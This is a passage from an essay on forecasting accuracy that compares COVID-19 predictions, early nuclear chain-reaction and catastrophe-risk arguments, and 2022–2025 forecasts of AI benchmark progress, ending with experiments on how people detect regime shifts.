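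Some epidemiologists gave much stronger warnings in February. Fortune (2020) reported on 10 February that modellers expected about 500,000 infections in Wuhan, where the authorities had counted 16,902 cases. *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* (Petropoulos and Makridakis, 2020) cites a Harvard professor's warning that 40% to 70% of the world's population might catch the virus within a year. The 1.22 billion infections before 2021 were about 16% of the world's population, so the professor was right that a pandemic was likely but probably overestimated its size.

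A month later, experts erred in the other direction. In mid-March, Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich of the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked infectious-disease researchers how many cases the United States would report by 29 March, and the news site FiveThirtyEight published the results. The experts' average estimate was about 20,000, but the reported count was over 120,000. Hot Air (2020), a conservative American blog, suggests that they may have misjudged the growth in testing rather than the spread of the virus. American laboratories went from running 10,000–15,000 tests a day to about 100,000 during those two weeks.

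Tetlock told Time, in remarks that Penn Today reproduces, that experts were very good at warning of the basic danger but perhaps less adept at adapting afterwards. The February warnings and the March survey fit that description. But superforecasters were also slow to adapt on the case-count question, and no shared question from those weeks allows a fair ranking of the three groups.

### Earlier outbreaks and a doubling time

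A forecaster working from a reference class in February 2020 would probably have started with SARS, MERS and Ebola. SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2002–03, MERS had infected roughly 2,500 since 2012, and the 2014 Ebola epidemic reached about 30,000 cases. Good Judgment Open used the 774 deaths from SARS as the benchmark for another January question, and deaths from the new virus had passed that number by 9 February.

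By 20 February the confirmed cases outnumbered those from all three earlier outbreaks combined. The class could no longer supply a believable size, but it could still suggest how often such outbreaks stay limited. One simple method is Laplace's rule of succession. If *k* of *n* past outbreaks became pandemics, it estimates the chance that the next one will as

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

None of the three became a pandemic, so the estimate is 1/5, or 20%. Adding the 2009 swine flu, which did become one, gives 2/6, or 33%. The rule gives 3% only after about 31 outbreaks without a pandemic.

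The superforecasters' 3% could still be defended on 20 February. For the count of confirmed cases to pass 200,000 within a month, the virus had to spread widely and quickly, and laboratories had to detect the cases. A forecaster who gave a pandemic a 20% chance would arrive at 3% by assuming that, if one occurred, the count had a 15% chance of passing 200,000 in time.

The other method is to extrapolate. If cases double every *d* days, then after *t* days a count of *N*₀ becomes

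$$N(t)=N_0\times 2^{t/d}$$

By late February the case count was growing slowly in China and fast elsewhere, so it makes sense to hold the Chinese number fixed and extrapolate only the rest. WHO had counted 447 cases outside China on 13 February. The table projects a world total for 20 March from the growth between each count and the previous one.

| Count | Cases outside China | Doubling time since previous count | Projected world total, 20 March |
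|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WHO, 20 February | 1,073 | 5.5 days | 115,000 |
| WHO, 26 February | 2,918 | 4.2 days | 213,000 |
| WHO, 5 March | 14,768 | 3.4 days | 389,000 |
| WHO, 12 March | 44,279 | 4.4 days | 236,000 |

On 20 February, the projection and the superforecasters both pointed to fewer than 200,000 cases. For the total to pass 200,000, cases outside China had to double every 4.2 days, faster than they had been doubling. More than half of the cases outside China were on the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship in quarantine off Japan, so they were weak evidence about spread elsewhere. The two methods began to differ around 26 February, when the projection crossed 200,000. By 5 March it was far above that, but the superforecasters had hardly changed their forecasts.

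The projections are unstable. Extrapolating from just the three days to 29 February would have given about 820,000. Petropoulos and Makridakis published live extrapolations every ten days. At the end of January they forecast 209,000 cases worldwide by 10 February, nearly five times the actual number. Their next forecast was only 8% too high. They then forecast 83,000 for 1 March, when the count was 88,000, and 112,000 for 11 March, when it was almost 127,000.

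They had extrapolated the world total, in which China's slowdown hid the growth elsewhere. They write that February's slower trend suggested the virus would cause no serious problems, particularly outside China. A forecaster who extrapolates must therefore decide which cases to include, much as one who uses base rates must choose a reference class.

### Korea, Italy and Iran

SARS was a good comparison only if health authorities could still find and stop most chains of infection. WHO's report of 20 February contained better evidence on this than the curve. It listed Iran's first two cases, both fatal, and cited an estimate that the virus killed 0.94% of the people it infected. At that rate, two deaths would be expected from about 200 infections, most of them probably some weeks old. Two deaths are too few for a precise estimate, but they strongly suggested that Iran had missed many cases.

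By 29 February, signs of wider spread were hard to ignore. WHO reported local transmission in South Korea, Italy and Iran that day. Since 20 February, cases had risen from 104 to 3,150 in South Korea, from 3 to 888 in Italy, and from 2 to 388 in Iran. Cases outside China, excluding the cruise ship, had risen from 452 to 5,304. Someone who expected containment, as with SARS in 2003, now had to expect it in several countries at once, at least one of which had found the virus late.

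By 13 March, new restrictions could barely affect the count of 20 March, although a shortage of tests could. Fortune reports that the Wuhan modellers assumed 5.2 days from infection to symptoms and another 6.1 days until confirmation. With a lag of about 11 days, most people whose cases would appear in that count had already caught the virus. In late February it was reasonable to argue that other countries might stop very rapid growth as China had, but that argument was much weaker by 13 March.

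Eurasia Group, explaining the superforecasters' numbers that day, noted that the count had recently risen by about 7,000 in a day and would reach around 190,000 "at this rate". This assumes linear growth, but cases outside China were still doubling every 4.4 days. For the total to stay below 200,000, the doubling time had to lengthen immediately to about 5.6 days. Eurasia Group also acknowledged that faster spread and more testing could easily push the count past 200,000, which makes the 13% forecast look even lower.

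### A vaccine in less than a year

Forecasters could also base their estimates on past vaccines. Most had taken many years to develop, and the usual example of a fast one, the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, took about four. Decades of work had produced no vaccine for some diseases, such as HIV. Yet the United Kingdom authorised a COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

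Some experts moved away from the historical record very early. By the beginning of March, Anthony Fauci, who headed the US government's infectious-disease institute, was telling officials to expect a vaccine in a year to a year and a half. His estimate could be shorter than the old timelines because they included delays that governments could remove. Companies normally finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, and build factories only when they expect approval. In 2020 governments paid them to overlap these steps. Fauci's estimate wasn't a scored probability, and one success can't show that it was well calibrated. But it is a good example of adjusting a base rate by asking which of the steps behind it would differ this time.

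### Ebola and the 1.4 million cases that never came

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Ebola could reach 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. The epidemic ended with about 30,000 cases and, according to Slate Star Codex, "never really made it out of" Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. A forecaster who trusted the record of earlier Ebola outbreaks, none of which had spread widely, would have been right to doubt that cases would reach a million.

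Past Ebola outbreaks were a good guide to whether the 2014–16 outbreak would be contained, but a poor guide to its size. The largest earlier outbreak had about 425 cases, roughly a seventieth of the final total in 2014–16. The CDC's upper projection was about 47 times too high with an allowance for unreported cases, and about 18 times too high, at 550,000, without it. A forecaster who had to give a single number might have done worse by copying the largest past outbreak than by extrapolating.

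The CDC was also describing what would happen without further intervention or changes in behaviour, but both occurred. Slate Star Codex suggests that people who raised the alarm, such as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, may have helped to contain the epidemic. A warning that prompts successful action will look like a false alarm if researchers score it as an unconditional forecast.

The two outbreaks differed partly in how they spread. People catch Ebola mainly through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is visibly ill or has died of it, so isolating patients and burying the dead safely can stop its spread. People who felt well could pass on the new coronavirus. In February 2020 the evidence for this was still incomplete, but WHO noted that 30 of the 1,073 people with confirmed infections outside China had no apparent symptoms when tested. Knowing how a disease spreads helps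 a forecaster decide which past outbreaks to count, much as knowing about weapons programmes helped proliferation specialists narrow down which countries might build a bomb.

### A poor class and a slow exit

Slate Star Codex concludes that the pandemic was hard to predict, because superforecasters missed it and the stock market reached a record high on 12 February. It mostly blames people who waited for proof when even a 10% chance of disaster justified precautions. *A failure of prediction?*, an unsigned post written after the pandemic had begun, disagrees that it was hard to predict. It argues that SARS was the one success in an almost complete failure to contain respiratory viruses that spread between people, so even the outside view should have been alarming. The writer also claims to have estimated an 80% chance of wide spread at the time. Nobody can score that estimate now, but the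 argument from past outbreaks doesn't depend on it.

A rough calculation with three hypothetical forecasters can compare the harm from a bad starting point with the harm from being slow to abandon it. Each day from 20 February to 12 March, they give a probability that there will be more than 200,000 cases.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---:|
| Starts at 3% and never moves | 0.94 |
| Starts at 20% and never moves | 0.64 |
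| Starts at 3%, moves to 50% on 26 February and 90% on 5 March | 0.35 |

The dates and sizes of the third forecaster's updates roughly follow the projections above, and hindsight makes them look easier than they were. Still, moving quickly away from a poor reference class would have helped more than starting with a better one. The larger mistake was staying near 3% into March, after the virus had begun spreading in several countries. Using a reference class wasn't the mistake, since extrapolation on 20 February also pointed to a figure below 200,000.

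This episode counts against conservative updating, which was associated with accuracy in the 2011–2015 tournament. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability, from 3% to 13%, but the evidence warranted a much larger increase. The episode is weaker evidence that the relationship generally reverses, because every forecast of the pandemic's size depended on the same outcome. A forecaster who raised the probability to 90% after every early doubling in cases would have done well in March 2020 but badly on whether Ebola would reach a million cases.

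## The nuclear chain reaction and warnings that proved false

Forecasters could compare COVID-19 with SARS and earlier pandemics. Physicists arguing in 1933 about whether anyone would get useful energy out of an atomic nucleus had no such precedent, because nobody had ever done it. Events later settled that argument. Other physicists have since asked whether a nuclear test might burn the atmosphere, or whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. These cases offer a rough test of whether distrusting a mechanism because nobody has seen it work helps to separate real dangers from imaginary ones.

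### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that expecting power from the transformation of atoms was "the merest moonshine". He knew how much energy atoms held and, according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. His remark was about firing protons from an accelerator at a target. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so few protons enter the nuclei, and the accelerator uses far more energy than the reactions release.

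Rutherford was right about proton beams, but he wrongly extended his conclusion to every other method. He is also quoted as saying that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable. His mistake was to overgeneralize from a sound physical argument about one mechanism, rather than to trust base rates too much.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a newspaper. He recalls in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) that an alternative occurred to him as he crossed a London street. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction, with each reaction supplying the neutrons for the next. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them.

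Suppose each reaction sets off an average of *k* more. After *n* generations, one reaction has become

$$k^n$$

If *k* is 2, about 81 generations are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. If *k* is 0.99, one reaction leads to only about a hundred in total before the chain dies out.

Szilard had no evidence that *k* could exceed 1 for any element. He first suspected beryllium because published masses implied that it should fall apart, but the physicist Hans Bethe later traced this to an error in the published mass of helium. Szilard's patent on the chain reaction, which he began filing in 1934, relied partly on heavier versions of the neutron that nobody had observed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. The chemist Chaim Weizmann failed to raise the £2,000 Szilard wanted for testing the elements one by one. On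 21 December 1938, after experiments had ruled out indium too, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, asking to withdraw it.

People who dismissed Szilard's specific proposals in 1934 were therefore right. Whether they were wrong to dismiss the general idea depends on the question they were answering. Suppose a tournament had asked every January from 1934 to 1942 whether anyone would achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction by December. Enrico Fermi's team did so in Chicago in December 1942, so the answer would have been "no" eight times and "yes" once. A sceptic who always said 10% would have averaged a Brier score of 0.10, and a believer who always said 50% would have averaged 0.25. If the tournament had instead asked once, in 1934, about the next ten years, the same two forecasts would have scored 0.81 and 0.25.

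### What fission changed

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn found that uranium splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January and saw at once that the fragments would probably release neutrons, because heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than lighter ones. For example, uranium-235 can split into barium and krypton. After absorbing a neutron, it has 144 neutrons, but the heaviest stable forms of barium and krypton have only 132 between them. Some of the 12 extra neutrons could turn into protons inside the fragments instead of escaping, so Szilard had reason to expect free neutrons but not to conclude that *k* would exceed 1.

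Ord (2022) says in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before the news of fission. Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week of the news. Their earlier lack of interest didn't stop them from recognising strong evidence.

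Szilard and Fermi still disagreed about the odds. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, to tell Fermi that the idea should be kept secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi pressed him, he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, which he put at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

Fermi's 10% forecast was too low but not foolish, because nobody had yet counted the neutrons that fission releases, and he later recalled that a small difference in their number would decide whether a chain reaction was possible. He also hadn't dismissed the new mechanism entirely. Rabi objected to what Fermi proposed to do about a 10% chance, and his objection would have been just as good if a chain reaction had turned out to be impossible.

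The physicists could test this mechanism cheaply. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium and put it inside a block of beryllium. The beryllium gave off slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons that appeared when he placed uranium nearby had to come from fission. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn found them in an afternoon. According to OSTI, a US government archive of scientific reports, their work, Fermi's and a French team's all indicated about two new neutrons for each one absorbed.

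Even then, Szilard got an important detail wrong. He and Fermi were inclined to think that uranium mixed with ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, until the physicist George Placzek pointed out that the water would absorb too many neutrons.

### The dispute over secrecy

Szilard writes that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep their results unpublished so that Germany wouldn't see them. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision. After Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* on 18 March, Fermi insisted that secrecy was pointless, and the head of the Columbia department eventually took his side.

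The researcher Katja Grace studied what Szilard's foresight achieved. *New report* (2015), a summary of her study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), credits him with several correct predictions, including bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. His secret patent neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military to it. His later efforts probably slowed the German project, but it fell far behind for other reasons. MIRI says nobody had independently checked these conclusions.

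### How a tournament rubric would mark Szilard

By the definitions used for the 2011–2015 tournament, Szilard's reasoning in 1933 would probably get the maximum score for "Speculative Terms", "Causal Reasoning" and "Inside View", each of which had a negative weight in at least one of the tournament models. It would score zero for "Statistical Reasoning". Fermi's answer would do better, if only because "remote possibility" fits a forecast of 10%.

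But Szilard's argument for beryllium would get almost the same marks as his argument for uranium. In both cases he inferred from the masses or composition of nuclei that neutrons should come out, and he was right only about uranium. Both arguments were uncertain in 1934, so it would have been reasonable to mark them down then. By February 1939, the useful step was to measure the neutrons, but the rubric has no mark for noticing that a decisive experiment is possible.

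### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to react with one another. If those reactions released enough heat to set off more, they could spread around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the US bomb project, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk this.

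Earlier explosions could not settle the question, because none had been nearly as hot. The physicists compared the energy the reactions would produce with the energy the hot air would lose, much as Szilard had to compare neutrons gained with neutrons lost. Their first calculations in 1942 convinced them that the fire could not spread. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602.

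Where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the danger look worse, such as that every collision between nitrogen nuclei would produce a reaction. Even so, they found that electrons in the hot air would radiate energy away faster than the reactions supplied it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

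The safety margin shrank at extreme temperatures, so they also asked whether a bomb could produce them. At about 100 billion degrees, the reactions could keep going only in a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of material, whereas the first nuclear test used about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

Scientists dismissed this danger almost entirely on the basis of a calculation. The calculation was strong, but Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out any external review. He compares it with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when US scientists expected an explosion of about 5 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Castle Bravo shows that experts can make a large mistake in a calculation they have every reason to get right, although the atmosphere's safety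 didn't depend on predicting a bomb's yield to within a factor of three.

### Black holes and strange matter

Critics of two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, warned of several ways collisions might destroy the Earth. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet, or a clump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself.

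Physicists had something like a base rate for the danger from particle accelerators. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon and stars for billions of years without destroying them, often with more energy than any accelerator can produce. Counting these collisions gave physicists a vastly larger reference class than counting past accelerators, but they needed theory to know that collisions were the right thing to count.

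Physicists also needed theory to correct a weakness in the comparison between cosmic rays and colliders. Debris from a cosmic-ray collision usually flies off very fast, but two beams that meet head-on could leave slow debris with more time to interact with the Earth. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how an influential study for RHIC allowed for this by estimating how much strange matter cosmic rays would make in open space, where it could slow down and end up inside new stars. The study concluded from the rate at which stars explode that the yearly risk was below 2 in a billion.

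For black holes at the LHC, Giddings and Mangano offered three arguments in 2008, each meant to hold if the previous one failed:

1. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost immediately.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it would have to shed its electric charge quickly to be more dangerous than the ones cosmic rays make, and a black hole that can't evaporate probably can't do this.
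3. If it could do both, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster in their paper, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The article objects that the chance of this estimate being wrong is much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

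Years of safe operation at the LHC are almost no help in choosing between 10⁻⁴⁰ and, say, one in a million.

### Self-replicating machines

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to copy themselves from whatever material they found might consume all life on Earth, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Nobody has built such a machine, so people who dismissed it as a near-term danger were right. But no calculation comparable to LA-602 shows that it is impossible, and bacteria show that small things can copy themselves. The best reason for dismissing the danger was that nobody was close to building such a machine. This was a status-quo forecast supported by some knowledge of the engineering, and it is little help in judging whether the danger would stay remote for a century.

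Grey goo, the burning atmosphere and the nuclear chain reaction all depend on a process that keeps itself going. Each can be described just as vividly as one thing becoming two, then four, then eight. The outcome in the two nuclear cases depended on whether gains exceeded losses, which physicists could measure for the chain reaction and calculate for the burning atmosphere.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

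Confidence in a calculation has limits of its own. If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, Ord and colleagues argue, that is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument being sound. The full probability is

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Then

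$$P(X)=10^{-9}\times 0.999+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 0.000001$$

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, so assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a paper isn't pessimistic. The RHIC study of strange matter had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the risk the study reported.

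Ord and colleagues also found what they consider a flaw in the RHIC safety case, which used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without correcting for survivorship. Tegmark and Bostrom made the correction after RHIC had been running for five years, and estimated a yearly risk below one in a trillion. If Thomas is right that survivorship doesn't distort such estimates, the omission mattered less than Ord and colleagues think.

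The weakest part of Ord and colleagues' method is the probability of catastrophe given a flaw. Many errors in a paper about black holes would not affect whether the Earth is safe. They admit that nobody knows what number to use, but they think this uncertainty makes a very low number hard to defend. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They wanted an argument that the chance was that low before the LHC went ahead.

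Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of a flawed safety proof is no reason to avoid dropping a pencil. Nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping it would end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. When someone does propose a plausible new mechanism for disaster, it therefore deserves some weight even before anyone has tested it. Independent safety arguments can reduce the remaining risk, as the three about black holes do, but they may rely on some of the same physics, in which case one error could undermine them all.

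The correction also limits confidence in arguments for danger. Imagine a ten-step argument that catastrophe is 90% likely, with a 5% chance of a serious flaw at each step. The chance that all ten steps are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the risk would be only 1% without the argument, the total is

$$0.60\times 0.90+0.40\times 0.01\approx 0.54$$

The estimate falls from 90% to 54%, and it would fall much further if each step were less certain. The same reduction applies to step-by-step arguments about AI. But a flaw in an argument for danger doesn't prove there is no danger. If the risk from other causes were 20% instead of 1%, the total would be 62%.

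This kind of error matters most for extreme forecasts. It can multiply a one-in-a-billion estimate by a thousand, but it would hardly have changed Fermi's 10%.

### The missing base rate

Knowing how often warnings about novel mechanisms have come true would help in estimating the risk when an argument fails, but nobody knows because no complete list of such warnings exists.

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* looked for past efforts, begun at least fifteen years ahead, to address unfamiliar dangers that few respected scientists took seriously. Its four examples all concern nuclear weapons. Three are actions by Szilard, and the fourth is the H. G. Wells novel that introduced him to the idea of atomic bombs. The list includes no false alarms, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate.

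People retell the warnings that came true. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from a website that warns about AI, recounts Szilard's street crossing and Fermi's 10% estimate. A story about Szilard's hopes for beryllium would cover the same events up to 1938 but have much less appeal.

The four dangers discussed here are also a poor sample for estimating how likely the next one is to prove real. One of the four did, so the rule of succession used for past outbreaks would put the chance at 2 in 6, or 33%. Adding 96 forgotten warnings that came to nothing would lower it to 2 in 102, or about 2%. The estimate would also depend on whether beryllium and uranium count as one warning or two, and whether black holes and strange matter do.

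A fair count would have to record warnings before anyone knew the outcomes. Even a careful observer in the 1930s would have struggled to do this, because the Admiralty sealed Szilard's patent in 1936 and the public couldn't read it until 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

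## Forecasts of AI progress, 2022 to 2026

Since 2021, forecasters have given probabilities for what AI systems would score on particular tests by particular dates, usually one to three years ahead. Many of those dates have passed, and forecasters have scored the predictions, which nobody did for the warnings of the 1930s because they weren't written down as probabilities. The mechanism is partly familiar, because software had been improving on tests for decades, but a program that reached gold-medal level at a mathematics olympiad would be the first of its kind.

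### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on the risks in question, who typically worked in universities, research laboratories or think tanks. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse these numbers.

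Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then debated in online groups with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and revised their forecasts. The incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise. Even so, Karger and colleagues found that neither side changed the other's views much in four months.

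There were 59 questions by the same account's count and 172 by the institute's, probably because many questions covered several dates. Some were about human extinction, but 38 of the 172 had known outcomes by mid-2025. Those 38 were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

### Four surprises about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probability that each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three are language models' scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

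| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly. A 9.7% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.82, and a 24.6% forecast has a score of 0.57. The superforecasters' median date for the olympiad gold was 2035, ten years too late.

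The experts were clearly closer than the superforecasters, but it is hard to say by how much. The experts gave the actual result on MATH 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the olympiad result 3.7 times. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But this treats the outcomes as independent, and all four depended largely on how quickly the same kind of system improved. If they are counted as a single outcome with the average ratio, the experts are favoured by a little under 3 to 1, which is modest evidence that they understood AI better.

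### Hydrogen, carbon capture and a tie

By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

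Superforecasters expected less technological change than experts did in both fields. Their forecasts were more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI. Whether expecting less progress improved accuracy in the tournament therefore depended on whether the specialists in a field were too hopeful or too cautious.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The four AI outcomes make up only about a tenth of the questions if each counts as one, so a group could do poorly on them and make up for it on the other questions.

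The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The median of many participants' forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

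The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the mix of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. When a quantity hardly changes, both rules give nearly the same answer, so such questions can't show which is better. The comparison is a useful warning against trusting reasoning because it is elaborate, but it is weak evidence about AI, where predicting the same score as last year and predicting the same *gain* as last year lead to very different forecasts.

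### An earlier contest, and who learned from it

The tournament's participants could have known that forecasters tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the results up to 2023. Superforecasters from Hypermind, a forecasting company, underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

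This seems to favour people who know how the systems work, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. The two accounts may concern different experts. A researcher who volunteers for a forecasting contest has probably thought about how fast AI is improving. Someone answering a broad survey of the field, such as the one AI Impacts ran in mid-2022, may never have done so, even if they know how to build a language model.

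The contest is also a reason to doubt that experts did better because they trusted novel mechanisms. A machine-learning researcher in 2022 might have argued from theory that larger models would learn to reason, or might have seen more recent scores than a generalist had. Either would lead to higher forecasts, so comparing the groups can't show which explanation is right.

### When small updates fail

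Making small, frequent updates went with accuracy in the 2011–2015 tournament. A simple model shows why the same habit can leave a forecaster far behind when a trend changes. Suppose AI progress jumps to a new, higher path, and each update closes 20% of the gap between the forecast and that path. After *n* updates the remaining share of the gap is

$$(1-0.2)^n=0.8^n$$

After five updates, 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the gap remains. This may not matter much for a three-year question if the forecaster updates monthly, but if the forecaster returns to the subject only once a year, the question will close before the fifth update.

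The problem gets worse if the target keeps moving. Let the true score rise by *g* points between updates, and let each update close a share *a* of the gap. The forecast eventually settles at a constant distance behind the truth:

$$\frac{g(1-a)}{a}$$

If the score rises by 10 points each time and the forecaster closes 20% of the gap, the forecast ends up 40 points too low and stays there. Closing 80% of the gap reduces the lag to 2.5 points.

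Large updates have a drawback too, because they move the forecast a long way whenever the news is misleading. Suppose each new measurement has a random error of about 15 points. The table shows the typical error of each forecaster's estimate of the current score, once the effect of the early updates has faded.

| True score | Closes 20% of the gap | Closes 80% of the gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stays the same | 5 points | 12 points |
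| Rises by 10 points each time | 40 points | 12 points |

Small updates do much better in the steady case because they average out the noise, but much worse in the rising case because they start from a baseline of no change. A forecaster can keep making small updates and avoid the lag by first adding the 10 points they expect the score to rise each period, then closing 20% of the remaining gap. Their typical error will be 5 points if the score does rise by 10 each period, but if it stays the same, their forecasts will end up 40 points too high.

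### Red balls and blue balls

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested whether University of Chicago students adjusted the size of their updates to the situation. In the first experiment, a computer drew ten balls, one at a time, from a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. After each ball, the students gave the probability that the switch had happened, and the researchers paid them using a proper scoring rule.

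The students knew the chance of a switch before each draw, *q*, which ranged from 2% to 20%. They also knew how different the bins were. The ratio *d* measures how much more likely a blue ball is from the blue bin than from the red one, and it ranged from 1.5 to 9. If the first ball is blue, the correct odds that the switch has happened are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times d$$

With a 20% prior chance of a switch and a likelihood ratio of 9, the odds of a switch after seeing a blue ball are 2.25 to 1, or 69%. With a 2% prior chance and a ratio of 1.5, the probability is 3%. The same blue ball should therefore raise the estimate much more in an unstable system with precise signals than in a stable system with noisy ones, where it should barely change it.

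Students adjusted for this difference, but not enough. In the least stable and most precise condition, a blue ball should have raised the median student's probability by 23 percentage points, but raised it by only 12. In the most stable and noisiest condition, it should have raised the probability by about 6 points, but raised it by 2. Massey and Wu call this pattern "system neglect", because people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it.

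People underreact in unstable systems and overreact in stable ones only in a relative sense. In the first experiment, students underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, and the shortfall tended to be larger when the system was less stable and the balls were more informative. As a share of the correct change, though, the median response was smaller in the stable, noisy condition than in the unstable, precise one. A second experiment, using sequences for which the correct final probability was about the same in every condition, gives stronger support for this pattern. Students still gave probabilities that were too high in stable, noisy systems and too low in unstable, precise ones.

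Outright overreaction is clearest in a third experiment, where 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch to the blue bin was more likely than not. On average, they first predicted blue when the chance of a switch was only 11% in the most stable and noisiest system, but 90% in the least stable and most precise one.

*Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) mentions a common objection to experiments like these, that people face an unfamiliar task with little chance to learn. In the first experiment of 2005, the students found out after each trial whether and when the switch had happened. They improved during roughly the first quarter of the session and then stopped improving, with much of the neglect remaining.

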